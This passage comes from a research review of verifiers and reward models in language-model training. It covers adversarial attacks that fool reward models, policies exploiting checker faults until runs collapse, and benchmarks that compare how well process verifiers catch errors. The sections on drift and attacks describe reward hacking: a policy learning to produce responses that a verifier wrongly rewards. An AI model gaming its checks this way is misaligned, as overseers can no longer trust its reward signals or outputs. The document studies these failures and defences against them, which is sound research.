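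The formula describes an optimum that a real run may never reach. Training can only reward responses that the policy produces, and it may end before the policy produces one that exploits the verifier. This fits the results above, where simple deceptions could fool both verifiers but the policy exploited only one.

### Adding attacks to ordinary training data

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, looked for such weaknesses before the policy could find them. Their method, Adv-RM, applies to reward models that score responses to general requests. These models learn from pairs of responses in which people preferred one, so a flawed response is a low-quality one and may not contain a reasoning mistake.

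An adversary based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct earns reward for responses that the target model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. The target must also score the response above its average for ordinary responses to the same request. This method treats disagreement between the two models as a sign of low quality, so it misses bad responses that both score highly.

Before any adversarial training, the attack worked on three leading reward models. Human judges agreed that the target had scored the worse response higher in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. Language models' judgements varied more, and one model confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the second target. In a simulated setting that used a large reward model in place of human judgement, the attack on an 8-billion-parameter model succeeded on all the test requests.

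Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 adversarial responses to the ordinary preference data, each paired with a normal response labeled as better, and trained a new reward model from scratch. They report that their attack no longer succeeded after two rounds. They trained a new adversary each round, but always by the same method. They used small reward models of their own, so there are no success rates for the three leading models after this kind of training.

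Defending against the adversary barely changed performance on ordinary preference data. The score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 83.3 to 84.0, with small losses on simple chat and safety and small gains on difficult chat and reasoning.

Policies trained with the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps. Unlike the APRM and SPC experiments, this one controls for extra data. The rival method RRM added two to five times as much data as the original dataset contained by pairing good responses with unrelated ones. It did well, but policy training was still less stable than with Adv-RM, which added much less data. The content of the adversarial examples therefore seems to matter more than their number. Using more than about 1,000 of them made the resulting policies worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety.

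Attacks on one reward model also had a weak effect on others, and the two Nvidia models shared no vulnerability that the attacks could exploit. An adversarial flaw depends partly on the verifier it fooled, so a collection of such flaws may be of limited use for training a different verifier.

Juneja and colleagues adapted Adv-RM to train a PRM, which scored 4.6 points below ReST-MCTS with GPT-OSS-120B and 20 points below it with Gemma-3-27B. Their version may understate how well Adv-RM can perform, because they were testing a rival method and had to change the training data and the type of model. The labels are another likely factor. APRM checks each error against a reference step, while Adv-RM infers low quality from disagreement, which may be a poor way to find a wrong step in mathematics.

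APRM remained effective when it supplied part of the reward for training Gemma-3-12B. The trained solver reached 86.8% on MATH500, compared with 83.0% using ReST-MCTS and 80.0% using only final-answer correctness. All three rewards included final-answer correctness, so a policy that exploited the PRM would still have lost reward for wrong answers.

### How common the drift is

The October 2026 survey *Checking the Checkers* finds that the harm from a verifier's errors depends less on their rate than on whether the policy can find and reproduce them. Random errors mostly slow learning. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards.

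Errors that the policy could trigger were far more damaging. Egashira and colleagues deliberately made an arithmetic checker accept any response with a particular feature. One feature cut the policy's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, and with another, accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a fault that worked only half the time. Whether a run collapses can also depend on chance. When Li and colleagues trained a policy against a language-model judge, five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed.

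This drift does not always occur. Zhang and colleagues found that gaps in unit tests gave some wrong programs undeserved rewards, but the problem did not grow over 800 training steps. A verifier can also catch fewer errors without being exploited. In one comparison outside reinforcement learning, a verifier without access to reference answers caught 68% of wrong solutions by weak models and only 17% of those by strong ones. Those errors were natural, so a fall in recall during training need not mean that the policy has become adversarial.

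The survey includes *From Accuracy to Robustness*, so it doesn't independently confirm that result. Its evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. The survey treats a steady loss of accuracy during training as a hypothesis for verifiers that compare answers with a reference, because researchers have mostly measured errors on fixed sets of outputs.

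Only seven of the studies tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their judge on attacks they had already discovered, which cut the average number of responses it wrongly accepted per run from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse. A new search still found attacks that fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time.

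## The same verifiers on planted-error and natural-error benchmarks

Verifiers that do well on PRMBench, a benchmark of planted errors, mostly also do well on ProcessBench, a benchmark of natural ones. But natural errors vary so much that a good score on one model's mistakes can be a poor predictor of performance on another's.

### Edited solutions and collected solutions

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBENCH* by having GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to contain a specified type of error. The eight types include contradictions between steps, missing conditions, confident false statements and redundant steps. In the notebook problem, a confident false statement might be "Clearly, 25% of 48 is 14". A ninth category contains only correct solutions and tests whether a verifier accepts different routes to the same answer. Volunteers checked a tenth of the 6,216 test cases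 and judged over 92% of the edits correct and reasonable.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ProcessBench*, instead collected 3,400 solutions that 12 open models had written to problems ranging from school to Olympiad level. Experts marked the first error in each solution or confirmed that it had none. In one solution, a model used the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and got 28 instead of 152. Three experts had to agree on each label, and Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three out of five experts agreed. Discarding these solutions makes the labels more reliable but may have removed some of the subtlest errors.

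The experts also found errors that an answer key would miss. In Omni-MATH, the hardest group, 51.8% of solutions with the right final answer contained a mistake, compared with 3.5% in school mathematics.

The two benchmarks use different scores. PRMBench scores the verifier on every step and adds two weighted F1 scores, one for wrong steps and one for correct steps. Random guessing gets 50. ProcessBench takes the harmonic mean of how often the verifier locates the first error in flawed solutions and how often it accepts correct ones. On one group of problems, the PRM Math-Shepherd located 18% of the errors and accepted 82% of the correct solutions, for a score of 29.5. A verifier that accepts every solution gets zero on ProcessBench, so a score of 30 there is not comparable to a score of 30 on PRMBench.

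### Nine verifiers with scores on both

The published scores, all from 2025 papers, are:

| Verifier | Source of its training errors | PRMBench | ProcessBench | ProcessBench, MATH problems only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Prompted, no verifier training | 68.8 | 87.9 | 88.9 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted, no verifier training | 66.8 | 61.9 | 63.6 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Not stated in *ProcessBench* | 65.1 | 42.1 | 53.6 |
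| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompted, no verifier training | 63.6 | 71.5 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | Not stated in *ProcessBench* | 61.1 | 36.4 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | Prompted, no verifier training | 57.4 | 45.5 | 52.1 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Natural, labelled much like Math-Shepherd's | 54.4 | 28.4 | 33.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Natural, labelled much like Math-Shepherd's | 54.2 | 26.6 | 33.8 |
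| Math-Shepherd-7B | Natural, labelled by repeated completion | 47.0 | 31.5 | 29.5 |

The two rankings agree fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. They differ mainly in how they place PRMs relative to prompted language models. Skywork-PRM-7B beats QwQ by 1.5 points on PRMBench but trails it by 29.4 on ProcessBench.

Some of this disagreement comes from differences in problem difficulty. PRM800K uses problems from the MATH collection, while more than half of ProcessBench comes from two harder collections, where the PRMs' scores fall steeply. On ProcessBench's MATH problems alone, Skywork-PRM-7B moves ahead of Qwen2.5-Math-72B, matching their order on PRMBench, and the rank correlation rises to 0.92.

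The position of the errors may also matter. PRMBench's first error comes at about the eighth step on average, while many of ProcessBench's come in the first few steps. Song and colleagues found that PRMs such as Math-Shepherd caught later errors more often, whereas the proprietary language models did about equally well at all positions. PRMBench may therefore favour PRMs for reasons unrelated to its errors being planted. ProcessBench used a majority vote over eight attempts for the open language models, which may have helped QwQ.

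About a quarter of PRMBench tests for redundant or circular steps, which a ProcessBench annotator might accept. But the nine verifiers rank in almost the same order on PRMBench's four categories of false or inconsistent statements, so this difference in standards doesn't explain the disagreement. A bigger concern is that *PRMBENCH* gives two scores for Skywork-PRM-7B, 65.1 in its main results and 36.2 in a later comparison. With the lower score, the rank correlation over all problems would be 0.73.

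Even a perfect correlation would be weak evidence about which errors to train on. The nine verifiers differ in size, base model and training, and a more capable model will tend to find both kinds of error. Zheng and colleagues describe the training errors for three PRMs, and all three learned from natural errors. So the comparison can't show how a verifier trained on planted errors would do on natural ones.

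Song and colleagues also tested whether PRMBench scores predict success at choosing between natural solutions. For each problem in two collections, seven PRMs each picked one of eight solutions by QwQ. Math-Shepherd had the lowest PRMBench score of the seven, 47.0, but chose correctly 74.3% of the time. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had the highest, 65.5, and chose correctly 73.4% of the time. The two rankings were almost unrelated, but all seven PRMs chose correctly between 72.7% and 75.1% of the time, so chance could have decided their order on this task.

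### Errors by stronger models

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu et al., October 2025) tested verifiers on natural errors by much stronger models. The benchmark contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent competition problems. In 78.5% of cases the problem is open-ended, such as a request for a proof, so a verifier can't just compare the final answer with a memorized one. Annotators spent over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps.

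One of the benchmark's tasks is the same as ProcessBench's, with the same scoring formula:

| Verifier | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 8.4 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B would have come second on both benchmarks in the earlier table, with 68.2 on PRMBench. Its score on Hard2Verify was less than half its score on ProcessBench, even though both benchmarks use natural errors. GPT-5 scored highest of the 29 verifiers, with 69.7. These scores are now a year old and don't show what the strongest current verifiers can do.

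The weaker language models failed mostly by accepting nearly every solution. Llama's published figures imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct solutions and located the first error in about 1% of the flawed ones.

Harder problems, stronger solution authors and a stricter standard may all have contributed to the lower scores. Pandit and colleagues counted a step as wrong if it lacked enough justification or depended on an earlier mistake. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input, and the verifier Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step. A verifier trained mainly to check calculations might not have learned to reject this kind of gap.

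The instructions also affected scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 52.5 to 62.8 when it was told to label every step instead of naming the first wrong one. Differences of a few points between benchmarks may therefore be unrelated to the source of the errors.

The difficulty of the errors also varied with which of the three models wrote the solution. Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote only four fully correct solutions out of 72, made the easiest errors to catch. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the hardest, although GPT-5 wrote more fully correct solutions, so a model's strength is not the only factor. Gemini also caught a smaller share of its own errors than of the other models' errors. GPT-5 did worst on Gemini's errors too, so Gemini may have missed them because they were harder, rather than because it has the same blind spots when checking solutions as when writing them.

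### Why stronger models' errors are harder to reject

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied more systematically how verification depends on which model wrote the solution. They had 15 language models, none specially trained as a verifier, solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model judge solutions by all 15. To compare solutions from different models fairly, they measured recall only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, and acceptance of correct solutions only on problems that every model had solved at least once.

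The verifiers' recall fell sharply as the models writing the solutions got stronger. The earlier figures of 68% and 17% are Qwen2.5-72B's recall in mathematics on wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B, respectively. The verifiers' acceptance rate for correct solutions was mostly above 70% and approached 100% for solutions by the strongest models.

Harder problems don't explain the fall in recall. When Zhou and colleagues grouped the problems by difficulty, the verifiers accepted correct solutions more often when the problems were easier, but recall showed no clear trend with difficulty. The verifiers often solved a problem themselves and compared answers, which can lead them to reject a correct solution when their own answer is wrong. When they rejected correct solutions to hard problems, 39.1% of their explanations contained such a mistake.

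Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall in recall to the kinds of errors that weak and strong models make. Weak models often make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. A weak model might calculate a £12 discount on the notebooks and then subtract £14. Strong models more often make one early mistake and reason consistently from it, as in the £46 solution, which is based on a misreading of the discount. A verifier can catch a contradiction, but not a misreading, by comparing two lines of the solution.

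A language model that searched the solutions for surface errors found fewer of them in stronger models' work, which supports this explanation. But stronger models' solutions may differ in other ways, including style. A more direct test would compare recall on surface errors with recall on coherent errors by the same author.

Wrong answer keys may also contribute. If the key to a problem is wrong, every model seems to fail, but a strong model's solution may be correct. A verifier that accepts that solution is right, although the test counts it as a miss.

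The better verifier, GPT-4o, lost some of its advantage over Qwen2.5-7B in filtering out wrong solutions as the models writing the solutions became stronger. Both verifiers are old, so this may not hold for newer ones. Neither was trained on a particular model's errors, so the fall in recall reflects the difficulty of the errors rather than a mismatch with the training data.

### Filters learned from one model's errors

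Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, did learn from one model's errors and test on another's. Their method, PALLA, shows a language model valid and invalid outputs and has it write short Python functions that recognise the invalid ones. These functions, called prefix filters, can reject an output before it is finished. The researchers learned separate filters for five models on each of four tasks:

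| Task | Errors caught by a model's own filters | Errors caught by other models' filters |
|---|---|---|
| Code in MLIR, a language used in compilers | 69.4% | 24.4% |
| Chemically valid, drug-like molecules | 56.7% | 13.9% |
| Summaries without private data | 83.4% | 68.1% |
| TypeScript code that compiles | 68.6% | 65.3% |

Unlike the benchmark comparisons, this one includes filters learned from the target source. Every model's errors also count towards both columns, so the gap between the columns can't arise just because some models' errors are harder to catch.

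Transfer was low for MLIR and molecules because the models made different mistakes. In MLIR, Qwen2.5-7B often called an operation that doesn't exist, while Llama-3.1-8B often put a percent sign in the wrong place. In summaries, all the models tended to leak names, often in similar phrases such as "approved by John". A filter for one model's leaks therefore also caught many of the others'.

The high figure for TypeScript is misleading because some filters also rejected valid code. One filter for Qwen2.5-1.5B rejects any output that starts with whitespace, because for that model such outputs are almost always empty. Gemma often starts valid solutions with a new line, so the filter rejects most of its output, whether or not it is correct. Kim and colleagues report no false alarm rates alongside these transfer figures, so it is unclear how much the figures would fall after correcting for wrongly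 rejected code.

A model's errors can also change without retraining. A first round of filters cut one type of syntax error in Qwen2.5-1.5B's TypeScript from 260 of 500 outputs to seven. Another type of error then rose from 23 to 51, and the researchers needed a second round of filters to catch it.

These results probably overstate the problem for verifiers that reason about a solution. PALLA targets the tendencies of one model, and most of its filters detect specific text patterns. It also deals mostly with invalid outputs rather than reasoning mistakes.

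### Checks that carried over better

*AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) reports better transfer with a similar approach. A language model writes a few Python checks from examples of right and wrong outputs, then repeatedly revises them after seeing which outputs they misjudged. The model is instructed to favour checks that would work on similar tasks, and the final sets contain only one to six checks.

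Pezeshkpour and Hruschka learned the checks from GPT-4.1's outputs and applied them unchanged to outputs by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They repeated this with five language models as the writer of the checks. The average gains in F1 from revising the first draft were:

| Benchmark | Gain on GPT-4.1's outputs | Gain on Gemini's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 24.3 points | 21.9 points |
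| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 16.6 | 15.2 |
| ComplexFuncBench (calls to external functions) | 38.8 | 10.5 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 22.0 | 23.0 |

Nearly all of the improvement carried over on three benchmarks, but only about a quarter carried over on function calls. Almost all of that quarter came from one set of checks, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gained 50.6 points. The other four sets changed by between −3.6 and 5.6 points.

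The figures for GPT-4.1 are probably too high, because they appear to come from the same outputs that guided the revisions. This makes the transfer on the other three benchmarks more impressive. But Gemini answered the same problems as GPT-4.1, so the experiment didn't test the checks on a new model and new problems at once. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also didn't learn any checks from Gemini's outputs, and such checks might have done even better.

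The checks may have transferred partly because the revisions reduced the share that looked only for required content and increased the share that tested whether an output contradicted itself. A contradiction is a problem whichever model wrote it, unlike an opening blank line, which may matter for only one model.

### Verifiers trained on an older model's mistakes

An older model's mistakes can still be useful training data. Zheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K, whose solutions all come from one model, and tested it on solutions from 12 other models in ProcessBench. It scored 56.5, compared with 42.1 for Skywork-PRM-7B, which also started from a Qwen2.5-Math model. They attribute the higher score to PRM800K's human labels, which avoid the errors that come from labelling steps by repeatedly completing the solution.

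However, a verifier's recall can fall when a new model makes the same kinds of errors in different proportions. Suppose a verifier catches 90% of surface errors and 30% of coherent ones. Its recall is 78% on the old model if 80% of that model's errors are surface errors, but 42% on the new model if only 20% are. The verifier may also have had few coherent errors to learn from.

The false alarm rate may not reveal that a verifier is missing more errors. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, verifiers missed more errors as the models writing the solutions improved, but they also accepted more of the correct solutions. A developer who switches to a stronger model could therefore see fewer complaints about the verifier even as it becomes less useful.

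Retraining a neural verifier on the new model's errors might recover some of the lost recall, but none of these studies shows how much, because none trained the same verifier on each model's errors in turn.
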